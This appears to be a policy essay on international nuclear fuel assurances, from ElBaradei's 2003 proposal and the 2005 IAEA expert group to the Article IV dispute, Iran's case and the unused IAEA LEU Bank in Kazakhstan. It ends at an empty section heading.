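# Multilateral nuclear fuel assurances and the unused IAEA fuel bank

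## What ElBaradei and the 2005 expert group proposed, and why

A nuclear fuel assurance is a promise of supply, or a reserve of uranium, meant to keep a country's reactors running if its usual supplier cuts it off. Since 2003 governments have argued over whether to provide such assurances internationally, in the hope that fewer countries would then build their own uranium enrichment plants, which can also produce uranium for bombs. The main result is the LEU Bank, a reserve of low enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It is owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a policy-making body of member states, approved the bank in December 2010. The bank has held its stock since 2019, and as of August 2024 no state had asked for any of it.

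### One plant, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons usually need 90% or more. Most new enrichment plants feed uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium and fluorine, into centrifuges, which are cylinders spinning at high speed. The heavier molecules, which carry uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pass it through many in sequence. The same process can enrich uranium beyond 5%, up to the levels needed for weapons.

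Most of the effort also comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Enriching to 3.5% means removing roughly 800 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 200. Reaching 20% means removing another 165, and going from there to weapon grade means removing fewer than 30 more. Counting atoms exaggerates the effect, because the effort is not exactly proportional to the number removed. The industry measures effort in separative work units. By that measure, enriching natural uranium to 3.5% takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and enriching it to 20% takes nine-tenths. These figures come from the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the report of an expert group that the agency's director general had appointed. The report estimates that the centrifuges needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium would fit in a good-sized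 conference room, and that an existing plant could produce that much in as little as a few months. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low enriched uranium (LEU).

The other civilian route to a bomb is reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids neither activity. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection of their nuclear material. In return, Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Article IV protects civilian nuclear work. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy ...". Those two articles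 prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV also gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may build an enrichment plant, open it to inspectors and run it lawfully for years, then leave the treaty on three months' notice and keep the plant. Specialists call this "breakout", and North Korea's announced withdrawal had made it a pressing concern by 2003.

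### ElBaradei's argument

In October 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, argued in *Towards a Safer World*, an article in The Economist, that the margin had become too thin. Most experts, he wrote, believed that a state with a full fuel cycle could make a weapon within months of deciding to break its commitments. The treaty's negotiators had assumed that few countries would know how to make one, but by 2003 some estimates put the number at 35 to 40. Export controls were also weakening because so much of the equipment has civilian uses. For example, the shielded cells used to make medical isotopes can also be used to separate plutonium. Before 1992, Iraq had pursued six enrichment technologies at once and shopped for parts in more than ten countries. Fewer than a fifth of states had completed an Additional Protocol, the further agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look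 for undeclared nuclear activity.

Better inspection would help against states that cheat, but it would do much less about a state that follows every rule until the day it withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ElBaradei's proposal addressed this second problem in three parts. First, governments would agree to restrict civilian enrichment, reprocessing and handling of weapon-usable material to facilities under multinational control, with an assurance that legitimate users could get their fuel. Second, the industry would move to reactors and fuel systems designed to avoid weapon-usable material. Third, countries would consider managing and disposing of their spent fuel and radioactive waste together; more than 50 countries were keeping spent fuel in temporary storage.

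ElBaradei meant his restriction on nationally run enrichment and reprocessing plants to apply to countries with and without nuclear weapons. The same framework would end the production of new material for weapons in all countries and include a disarmament programme with a timetable. States outside the NPT (he named India, Israel and Pakistan) would also take part. Once in force, the framework would be a "peremptory norm" of international law, from which no later government could withdraw. As a condition of the restriction, users would be guaranteed fuel because they would no longer run such plants alone. Early in 2005 ElBaradei added an interim measure, a five-year moratorium on new enrichment and reprocessing plants.

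Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the fullest explanation of what shared control would achieve that inspectors could not. Partners in a joint plant watch one another from the inside every day, which makes cheating harder and riskier. A host government could still seize the plant, but it would have to throw out its partners' staff and openly quarrel with several governments at once. A few large plants would also need fewer inspectors than many small ones, and would probably enrich uranium more cheaply.

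Another argument for a shared alternative is that it would make a national enrichment programme harder to justify and alert other governments sooner. Enrichment plants cost so much to build that they make commercial sense only for a large fleet of reactors or for export. If a country with one or two reactors can buy fuel securely at market prices and still insists on its own plant, other governments have reason to ask why. Yudin concedes that no such arrangement would stop a state determined to have a weapon or the full fuel cycle.

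### The expert group and its two tests

In March 2004 ElBaradei told the Board that the spread of these technologies could be the "Achilles' heel" of the non-proliferation system, and in June he appointed a group to study the options. Bruno Pellaud, a Swiss former head of IAEA safeguards, chaired the group. The members came from 26 countries and served in a personal capacity. They included an Iranian former ambassador, a US State Department official, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, and officials from India, Pakistan, Egypt and Brazil.

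Another existing proposal was to deny the technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not yet have it. In the IAEA's magazine in March 2005, Pellaud presented denial and multinational control as the two ways of tightening the NPT. He thought denial was unpromising because most states without nuclear weapons would not accept further restrictions. ElBaradei had similarly told the group at its first meeting that new approaches had to go beyond outright denial and apply regardless of a country's status under the NPT.

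The group's mandate was to analyse the options, set out the incentives and disincentives for cooperation, and review past experience. It met for four separate weeks between August 2004 and February 2005. The report's foreword says that the members agreed to forward the report, but did not all agree that multilateral arrangements were desirable or feasible, and reached no consensus on the value of each. At the launch, the IAEA quoted Pellaud calling such approaches "needed and worth pursuing" and described this as the group's consensus, but the foreword is a safer guide to the members' views.

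The group judged every option by two tests. The first, assurance of non-proliferation, measured how far an arrangement lowers the risk of diversion or theft of material, leaks of technology, secret parallel programmes and breakout. The second, assurance of supply, covered how credible the guarantees are, what participants save, and whether the public and politicians will accept the project. The group acknowledged that these tests conflict. Giving partners access to centrifuge technology makes a joint plant more attractive to them but also spreads the knowledge the arrangement is meant to contain. Partly for this reason, the group listed each option's pros and cons relative to a national plant under existing safeguards and did not attempt a systematic ranking.

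It sorted the options into three types:

- Type I covers guarantees of service with no change in who owns the plants. The guarantor could be the enrichment companies, a consortium of governments, or the IAEA itself, holding the uranium or relying on suppliers' commitments.
- Type II converts existing national plants to multinational ownership.
- Type III builds new joint plants.

Type I is the easiest to set up and spreads no know-how, but the fuel still comes from the same few countries. It also leaves in place supplier consent rights, or "flags", which are conditions that a supplier state attaches to nuclear material, such as requiring its approval before anyone transfers the material. A guarantee that can be suspended for political reasons does little for a customer worried about politics. Types II and III go further towards shared control, but they are harder to manage, bring disputes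 over property and, in some versions, widen access to the technology.

Two European joint enterprises already existed. Urenco grew out of a treaty that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands concluded at the start of the 1970s. A committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, customers and transfers of technology, while managers run the business. From 1993 the company concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany, so that a partner that left would struggle to build new capacity alone. In Eurodif, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran paid for a single plant in France and took enriched uranium in proportion to their shares, but only France held the technology.

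The IAEA group counted both Urenco and Eurodif as successes, and thought Eurodif the better model where most partners had not already mastered enrichment. It also recorded problems at both companies. Urenco's partners could not agree on one centrifuge design and revised the ownership formula several times. Italy had to pay for the 23% of Eurodif's output it had taken, even though it could not use it. Iran had the same problem but got most of its investment back. Neither company had non-proliferation as its stated purpose. Urenco's founders wanted enrichment at a competitive price, and the group concluded that a multinational plant needs a sound business case just as a national one does. The precedents show that joint enrichment can work among friendly governments with reactors to fuel, but they don't show that it would work for the countries people were worried about in 2005.

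### What the group said about supply

Although the rest of the report is urgent in tone, its pages on assurance of supply begin by describing a market that was working. World enrichment capacity was about 50 million separative work units a year, demand was 38 million, and the group expected supply to stay ahead for a decade. It cited a Finnish power plant that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries, had it converted to hexafluoride in three and hired three companies to enrich it. For most buyers, then, the market already provided most of what an assurance would. The group added that this might not be true for every country, and that a supplier state could still cut off a customer to gain leverage for reasons unrelated to weapons.

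For that case, the group considered a fuel bank and what it might hold. Finished fuel assemblies were unsuitable because fabricators tailor them to a particular reactor. Pellets are also tailored, though less so, and uranium oxide powder degrades. Uranium hexafluoride can be stored for long periods, is easy to transport and suits almost any customer, but it is also the form that a country breaking its commitments could most easily enrich further. A "virtual" bank, made up of suppliers' promises, would avoid the cost of a stockpile, but its uranium would stay in the countries that nervous customers trust least. The group also said that the industry would already have built a fuel bank if one could make money.

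It then listed what customers might demand before relying on any such scheme. They might want a variety of suppliers, a substantial quantity of uranium free of national conditions on its use, and reserves large enough for an emergency, like the oil stocks that industrial countries keep. They might also want quick, non-discriminatory decisions to release fuel, prices close to the market's, and a neutral procedure for judging whether a customer was meeting its non-proliferation commitments.

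An IAEA guarantee would come nearest to meeting these demands, since the agency has a wide membership and a reputation to protect. But the Board would have to approve any guarantee, so a customer would have to deal with 35 governments instead of one or a few. The IAEA group asked what real value such a guarantee would add for a state that wanted one, but left the question open.

In exchange for the guarantee, a recipient state under the IAEA option would probably have to give up its own enrichment and reprocessing and accept the Additional Protocol. Elsewhere the report limits the renunciation to the life of the supply contract, and it does not settle where permitted research ends and forbidden development begins.

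### Why the earlier attempts had failed

None of this was new. India's nuclear test of 1974 and the oil crisis had led governments to expect a rush of reactors and, with it, an international trade in plutonium. Yudin recalls a forecast from the period of 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000; the actual figure in 2008 was 372. Between 1975 and 1987 a string of international bodies looked for ways to share the sensitive parts of the industry:

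- The IAEA's study of regional fuel cycle centres (1975–77) found them technically sound and cheaper than national plants, provided that uranium stayed expensive. Within three years of the study the price had fallen below the level at which even a regional reprocessing plant would pay.
- The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80) concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than another from the standpoint of proliferation. It also discussed two back-up schemes for supply emergencies, a network of mutual commitments and an international fuel bank.
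- An expert group on storing plutonium under IAEA supervision (1978–82) ended without consensus.
- The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply (1980–87) took up the idea of emergency back-up and could not agree on it, or on the principles that should govern nuclear trade. Many members without nuclear power programmes refused any piecemeal deal.

A United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation, seven years in preparation, also broke up in 1987 with no specific conclusions.

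Pellaud, writing in the IAEA magazine, blamed the failure of earlier efforts on a lack of political will. The report's historical chapter gives a more useful explanation: the parties mainly could not agree on what a state must promise to take part. They also disagreed about reprocessing, and the slowdown in reactor building then removed the urgency. If that account is right, the obstacle in the 1980s was the same exchange of restraint for supply that the group was now recommending. The group hoped for a better result because fears of proliferation had grown and governments had more experience of safeguards and fuel markets. These changes gave governments reasons to want a deal but did little to settle its terms.

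The group did not expect to impose any. A binding rule that only multinational plants may enrich uranium would, it said, change the scope of Article IV, whose wording and negotiating history leave each party in good standing free to choose its own fuel cycle. The political climate made such a rule unlikely any time soon. States without weapons would probably agree only if it covered every country and came with further disarmament, and perhaps only after a treaty ending the production of material for weapons. ElBaradei had asked for all of that together. The group put the binding rule off and recommended voluntary arrangements, which it described as complementary to safeguards and export controls. Its five suggestions, for gradual introduction, were:

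1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government backing, including fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks.
2. Develop international supply guarantees in which the IAEA takes part, for instance as administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage the voluntary conversion of existing plants to multinational ones.
4. Create new joint plants by voluntary agreement, especially regional ones.
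5. If nuclear power expands widely, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or by continent.

### From shared control to back-up supply

Over the next two years or so, governments, companies and one private foundation responded, mostly to the first two suggestions. Yudin counts twelve proposals between September 2005 and June 2007, the last of which was a European Union list of criteria for judging the others. Three were long-term visions. Russia proposed a worldwide system of fuel centres open to all. The United States proposed a partnership in which advanced countries would lease fuel and take responsibility for it after use. Austria's proposal, which Yudin found bold and vague, was the only one that stayed close to ElBaradei's original idea. It would eventually bring every enrichment and reprocessing plant under multilateral control.

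Most of the other proposals dealt only with what happens when a delivery fails. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, suggested that enrichment companies cover one another's failed deliveries, backed by government stocks. Six supplier governments put forward a looser version. Britain offered to promise export approval in advance, and Japan proposed an early-warning system based on a register of each country's supply capacity. The United States set aside 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its military surplus to dilute into a fuel reserve under its own control. The LEU Bank grew out of an offer made in September 2006 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation. The group offered $50 million towards a stockpile under the IAEA's control if member states contributed another $100 million in cash or uranium.

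As the schemes became more modest, some also set looser conditions for access. The American reserve was for states that "forego enrichment and reprocessing", and the World Nuclear Association wanted a similar commitment on enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative left the conditions to the IAEA and its members, and described its bank as meant for countries that had made a sovereign decision to buy their fuel abroad. Charles Curtis, who chaired an IAEA special meeting on the subject that same month, said supporters saw the idea as a mechanism intended "solely as a back-up measure to the operation of the commercial market", whose users would give up none of their rights under Article IV. This made the idea much easier to accept but removed the promise of restraint that the 2005 group had expected in return.

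ElBaradei revised the sequence of his proposals. In the three-stage version that Yudin reports, assured supply comes first, multilateral control of new plants second, and the conversion of existing plants last. A supply scheme could then go ahead before the measures that would constrain anyone's enrichment. Yudin doubted that such a scheme would do much alone, because the market was already reliable and a back-up gave customers only a modest reason to join. He thought a share in ownership and profits, or an offer to take away spent fuel, would attract them more.

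Two of the twelve proposals involved sharing an enrichment plant in the nearer term. Germany proposed building a new plant on territory that a host country would place under IAEA administration, though Yudin expected that finding a host would be difficult. Russia let other governments become part-owners of an enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia. In 2009, when Yudin wrote, Kazakhstan held 10% of the shares and Russia held the other 90%. The centre owned no centrifuges, and its foreign shareholders were to have no access to the enrichment technology.

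## The objection that fuel assurances erode the right to enrich, and the case of Iran

By 2009, several of the surviving proposals did not require customers to give up anything, but many developing countries still opposed them. Most belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of mostly developing states that often takes common positions at the IAEA and in NPT meetings, or to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries with much the same membership. They worried about what would happen to the right in Article IV once governments had an officially approved substitute for exercising it, though they did not object to buying fuel abroad.

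### The argument from Article IV

NAM's members within the treaty set out their position at length in the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013), a working paper for a preparatory meeting of the treaty's parties. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. Article IV recognises the right of all parties, without discrimination, to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
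2. The treaty excludes no technology, equipment or material for being "sensitive". It requires only that they be under full IAEA safeguards.
3. Each party may therefore choose its own fuel-cycle policy, up to and including a full national fuel cycle.
4. Any measure aimed at hampering this right, even partly, upsets the treaty's balance of rights and obligations and widens the gap between developed and developing countries.

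By this argument, an offer of fuel to states that renounce enrichment looks like a measure of the fourth kind, because it rewards countries for not using a right while the suppliers keep the plants they ask others to forgo. The group doesn't state that last step, but it rejects "in principle" any attempt to discourage peaceful activities because of their alleged sensitivity. It also objects to exporters making the Additional Protocol a condition of trade.

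This objection conflates two claims. The first is that nobody may forbid a party in good standing to enrich. The second is that countries with the technology must share it with the rest, so export restrictions themselves breach the treaty. The first could be true without the second, since a state could be free to build centrifuges even if nobody had to sell them to it. The second claim rests on the treaty's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange of equipment and information, and a supplier can reply that "possible" leaves room to refuse.

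### Bush's proposal

Some of the suspicion came from a speech President George W. Bush gave in February 2004, four months after ElBaradei's article in The Economist. In the speech, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004), Bush described the treaty's tolerance of civilian enrichment as a "loophole" that North Korea and Iran had exploited. He proposed that the leading exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to states "so long as those states renounce enrichment and reprocessing". The 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, would also refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. Bush also proposed that, from the following year, only states that had signed the Additional Protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian programmes.

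ElBaradei had wanted everyone's plants under multinational control. Bush would have left existing plants where they were and treated countries differently depending on whether they had plants in 2004, whatever their record of compliance. The suppliers' group itself excluded several countries with significant nuclear capabilities, such as India and Israel, as the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy organisation, pointed out at the time. The group never adopted the flat ban, and in 2011 it settled on criteria for buyers, including NPT membership and full safeguards. But fuel assurances had first been put to governments together with a demand that countries give up enrichment, and they never entirely lost that association.

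The Heritage Foundation also defended Bush's policy on legal grounds. In *President Bush's Global Nonproliferation Policy*, it complained that governments had done too little to define "in conformity", the condition that Article IV attaches to the right. It argued that countries developing nuclear power do not need enrichment or reprocessing plants, so suppliers may reasonably require them to renounce such plants before selling them fuel.

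### Three readings of one sentence

Britain put a version of this reading to the treaty's 2026 review conference, one of the meetings its parties hold about every five years. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), the British delegate told a committee in May that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. She argued that the right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on conformity with Articles I and II, so it cannot be an automatic entitlement to sensitive technology. Iran's delegate replied that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, that enriching to 60% is therefore not in itself prohibited, and that the right is unconditional.

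Article IV does not mention enrichment, and "production" there refers to nuclear energy, so the British delegate can fairly deny that it names a right to enrich. But nothing the delegate cited prohibits enrichment by a state that keeps its other obligations. Iran is right that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels, but wrong that the right has no conditions, since the sentence it relies on requires a peaceful purpose. A high level of enrichment without an evident civilian use is still evidence about purpose.

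A third reading, that the treaty neither grants a right to enrich nor forbids enrichment, fits the text better than the other two. This reading is close to the view of the IAEA's 2005 expert group, which conceded that a party in good standing is free to choose its own fuel cycle. It supports NAM's claim that nobody may forbid such a party to enrich, but gives much weaker support to the claim that suppliers must provide the means.

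The usual reply to NAM, which avoids treaty interpretation altogether, is that fuel assurances are voluntary, so a country that dislikes the terms can carry on as before and has lost nothing. This works against the charge that an offer takes away a right, but less well against the worry about pressure, because supporters of fuel assurances have themselves argued that a secure foreign supply would make a national plant harder to justify. If that argument is correct, the existence of a bank means that a country that wants to enrich has to explain why. Supporters can say that having to give an explanation, even an awkward one, is very different from losing a right, and I think most lawyers would agree.

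 A government that expects sanctions to follow the question may find the distinction less comforting.

### The deadlock of 2009 and the vote of 2010

In June 2009 ElBaradei asked for a detailed plan for a fuel bank by September, and the developing states on the Board refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009), reported that these states would not support anything that could endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to their own fuel cycle. They refused even though the Nuclear Threat Initiative had pledged $50 million, Russia had offered to host a bank at Angarsk, and President Barack Obama had endorsed the idea in Prague that April. IAEA officials insisted that talks had not stopped completely.

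India reportedly led the opposition, although it has never joined the NPT and so has no Article IV right to defend. In their 2013 paper, NAM's treaty members even urge suppliers to refuse nuclear trade with countries that, like India, are outside the treaty and lack full safeguards. Dislike of a world divided into suppliers and customers probably united the opponents more than any shared reading of the treaty did.

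The Board approved the LEU Bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which all had past or present enrichment programmes, abstained. The terms addressed the main objection by not requiring states that used the bank to give up their own fuel cycles and by preserving members' rights to build or expand them.

That concession probably made the bank possible, but it also weakened the bank as a restraint on enrichment. The 2005 group had expected countries to renounce enrichment, but the 2010 terms let a country draw uranium from the bank while building its own centrifuge plant. The bank can discourage a country from building a plant only by removing one of the reasons for wanting one.

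NAM's treaty members were still not satisfied. In 2013 they only took "note" of the Board's decisions, remarked that it had reached them through a vote, and asked for consensus among all IAEA members in future. In the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), Indonesia repeated the demand for consensus and urged caution about the technical, legal, economic and political aspects of fuel assurances. With the renunciation condition gone, the fourth step of their argument no longer applies well to the bank, but they still object to the procedure and fear what a later scheme might require.

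### Iran's experience of foreign supply

Proponents of fuel assurances most often had Iran in mind, and Iran has more reason than most countries to distrust foreign suppliers. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had built in Tehran, and Argentina eventually supplied replacement fuel. The German builders of the Bushehr power station left it unfinished, and Russia took over the work in the 1990s. Iran also received no enriched uranium for its stake in Eurodif.

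The record is less one-sided than Iranian officials make it sound. The revolutionary government itself cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme. Iran also hid enrichment work from inspectors for many years before its plant at Natanz came to light in 2002, and worry about fuel supply does not explain that secrecy. Enrichment would not have made Bushehr independent either, since somebody would still have had to turn the uranium into Russian-designed fuel assemblies. Still, suppliers did cut Iran off for political reasons, which is what a fuel bank is meant to protect against.

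Foreign governments made Iran several offers:

- In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered assured fuel if Iran gave up most fuel-cycle work. Iran rejected the terms within days.
- Russia then proposed a joint enrichment company on Russian soil. Iran insisted on keeping some enrichment at home. Its own counter-proposal, which President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had made at the United Nations in September 2005, was to let foreign companies become partners in the plant in Iran.
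- In June 2006 six powers offered a share in a Russian facility and a reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran alone, with IAEA involvement. Iran would not suspend enrichment to begin the talks.
- In October 2009 the powers suggested that Iran send out 1,200 kilograms of LEU and receive fuel for the Tehran reactor in return. Iran wanted to hand over its uranium only when the fuel arrived, and on Iranian soil. Brazil and Turkey revived the swap in May 2010, but by then Iran had more uranium and had begun enriching to nearly 20%, and the United States pressed on with sanctions.

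Distrust of supply helped cause the 2009 swap to fail, because neither side would hand over its material first. The other offers failed over whether Iran could enrich at home, and a better supply guarantee would not have settled that. The 2015 nuclear deal, which did take effect, allowed Iran to enrich up to 3.67% within strict limits. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%. In spring 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium, but the talks again stalled over enrichment in Iran, this time over whether any of the consortium's centrifuges would be there.

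The LEU Bank supplies only countries for which the IAEA has found no diversion of declared material and whose safeguards record is not under consideration by the Board. Iran may have come closest to qualifying between late 2015, when the Board closed its inquiry into past weapons work, and 2019, when new questions about undeclared uranium arose, but the bank was empty for nearly all of that time. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which rules it out. Iran's delegate complained in 2026 that the resolution was political and had passed by a narrow, divisive vote. A customer in Iran's position would depend on the judgement of the 35 governments on the Board, as the 2005 group had warned, but supplying uranium despite such a finding would mean sending it to a country whose declarations inspectors could not confirm.

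### War, and a failed conference

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined later that month. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again. The treaty's guarantee of peaceful nuclear work and its ban on weapons were both at issue in the fighting when the NPT review conference opened in New York two months later.

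The early negotiations on Article IV went reasonably well. Most states praised the first draft's support for wider access to peaceful uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, but delegates differed over export controls. According to the UN transcript, China called for the removal of "excessive and unreasonable restrictions", and Cameroon proposed that governments justify any measure limiting the right under the treaty and submit it to periodic review. Canada objected to a passage on eliminating "undue constraints" because it regards export controls as a way to carry out the treaty.

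None of this became an agreed text. Flatoff and Kimball, in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), report that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The disputed paragraph said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy, in *One Day To Go* (2026), traces that wording to the third revision, where it replaced support for a diplomatic solution. The conference president did not put the final draft to a decision, so the review conference ended without a consensus document for the third time in a row. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), identifies the Iran conflict as the primary cause but suspects that the conference might have failed over something else without it.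 The parties' disagreement about enrichment is therefore unchanged, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

The talks to end the war depend partly on uranium that Iran has already enriched. According to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026), Iran has 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further. Most of it is probably underground at Isfahan, and inspectors have no access to it. In mid-June 2026 the two sides reached an interim agreement that was meant to lead to nuclear negotiations, but it soon collapsed.

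That same month RFE/RL, in *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*, reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of the stockpile. Kazakhstan already hosts the LEU Bank, but the bank stores uranium enriched to the level used in power reactors. Material at 60% would need a separate arrangement or would have to be diluted first. Custody would also serve a different purpose from the bank, since it would remove weapon-usable uranium from a country rather than assure its supply of reactor fuel.

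Qatar has led the mediation since. In late October, i24NEWS (2026) described a Qatari proposal for Iran to take specific nuclear steps in return for eased sanctions and some unfrozen funds. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Tehran had sent its own nuclear proposal, to be discussed only after Washington met seven demands, including lifting sanctions, releasing frozen assets and paying war reparations (*Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). Washington, however, wants nuclear issues included in any initial negotiations. On 1 December, Qatar's foreign ministry was still in contact with all parties but gave no date for talks to resume (Xinhua, *Qatar says contacts ongoing with all parties to revive U.S.-Iran negotiations*, 2026).

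## Why no state has drawn on the bank

The LEU Bank took nine years to fill after the Board approved it, although the money was in place before the vote. Warren Buffett funded the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2006 offer of $50 million, and by May 2009 governments had pledged the matching $100 million. Rauf (2015) lists $49.5 million from the United States, 25 million euros from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kazakhstan also contributed, bringing the total to $150 million. In 2015 the IAEA expected this to cover the first ten years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. By the time the bank was full, the IAEA (2019) expected the money to last at least 20 years.

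Kazakhstan and the IAEA negotiated the host agreement for about three and a half years and signed it in August 2015. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for the storage building and pays for its heating, electricity and staff. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakh authorities may not search or confiscate it. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On the ratification of the Agreement*, 2016). That deadline passed in January 2026, and Kazakhstan has shown no sign of leaving. *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the Kazakh delegate cited the bank in September as a contribution to fuel security, and that the two sides signed a plan this year for cooperation up to 2036. The agreement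 should therefore run until January 2037.

The French company Orano delivered the first 32 cylinders in October 2019. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, delivered the other 28 that December. Those 28, nearly half of the reserve, held Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched.

### How much 90 tonnes is

The IAEA lists the bank's stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride on its main page about the bank, but as 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) in its 2019 announcement. Fluorine makes up about a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 90 tonnes of the compound would contain only 61 tonnes of uranium.

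The 90-tonne figure must be the weight of the uranium, not of the hexafluoride that contains it. The IAEA says all 60 cylinders arrived full, and each is the industry's standard 30B type, which can hold up to 2,277 kilograms of hexafluoride. Ninety tonnes of uranium makes about 133 tonnes of hexafluoride, or about 2,220 kilograms per cylinder, which is very nearly full. If the 90 tonnes were hexafluoride, each cylinder would be only two-thirds full.

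The bank's uranium is typically enough for the first core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or for three reloads, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The market supplies more than 380 such reloads every year, according to Rauf, so the bank holds less than 1% of a year's supply. It also took little enrichment work to produce. If all the uranium is at 4.95%, the highest level the host agreement allows, and the enrichers left 0.25% uranium-235 in their waste, producing it took about 0.7 million separative work units. The world's plants could have done that work in roughly five days at their 2005 capacity.

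The bank's stock could last a country with one reactor three years or longer, but a country with a dozen large reactors would use it up within months. The small size is partly deliberate, since the IAEA did not want the bank to distort the market.

The Board set four conditions for a withdrawal, which Rauf summarises:

1. Something has disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state cannot obtain LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
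3. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covering all its nuclear material, and is complying with it.
4. The state has signed a supply agreement with the IAEA and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

The supply agreement also requires the state to use the uranium only to make fuel for the affected power plant. The state may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent, and it must follow the agency's safety standards. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's export controls.

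### The record since 2019

In August 2024 the Ulba plant said that no one had requested fuel from the reserve since it became fully operational in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This is the latest dated statement on requests. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a team of IAEA staff and outside experts reviewed the store's safety in September 2025 and that its leader was pleased with how the bank was functioning, but it does not mention requests. Probably no state has drawn on the bank since August 2024, because both Kazakhstan and the IAEA would have had good reason to announce a first release of fuel.

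The statement came from the company that stores the cylinders, though, and a government whose fuel supply was disrupted would approach the IAEA. The company might never hear of an informal inquiry that did not lead to a request.

### A working market and an unused policy

The simplest explanation is that no eligible country has run short of fuel. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, estimated that about 80% of the world's nuclear energy came from countries with their own enrichment plants or a share in a consortium. That share may well be higher now, because China, which enriches its own uranium, has built many reactors since then. Most countries were already content with a market of several independent suppliers, as the IAEA's 2005 group had also found. Glaser argued that fuel assurances largely solved a problem these countries did not have. The bank opened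 a decade later, and its record so far supports his argument.

The access rules make a withdrawal even less likely. A country qualifies only if it has a clean safeguards record and every available supplier has refused to supply it, which is an unusual combination.

Supporters of the bank can reply that it was always meant for unusual cases. When Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement, Thomas Countryman, a US assistant secretary of state, said that the bank "is not the first place you go to" for fuel. On this view the bank is a form of insurance, which can be worth having even if it is never used. Seven years of non-use are weak evidence that a reserve intended for rare emergencies has failed, but they don't show that it would work in one, since a useless reserve would also have gone unused.

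The bank is also less generous than the comparison with insurance suggests. An insurer compensates policyholders for their losses, but a state that draws on the bank has to pay for replacement uranium at the current market price. The bank therefore protects the state against a refusal to sell but not against a rise in price.

### Who could ask, and what they would get

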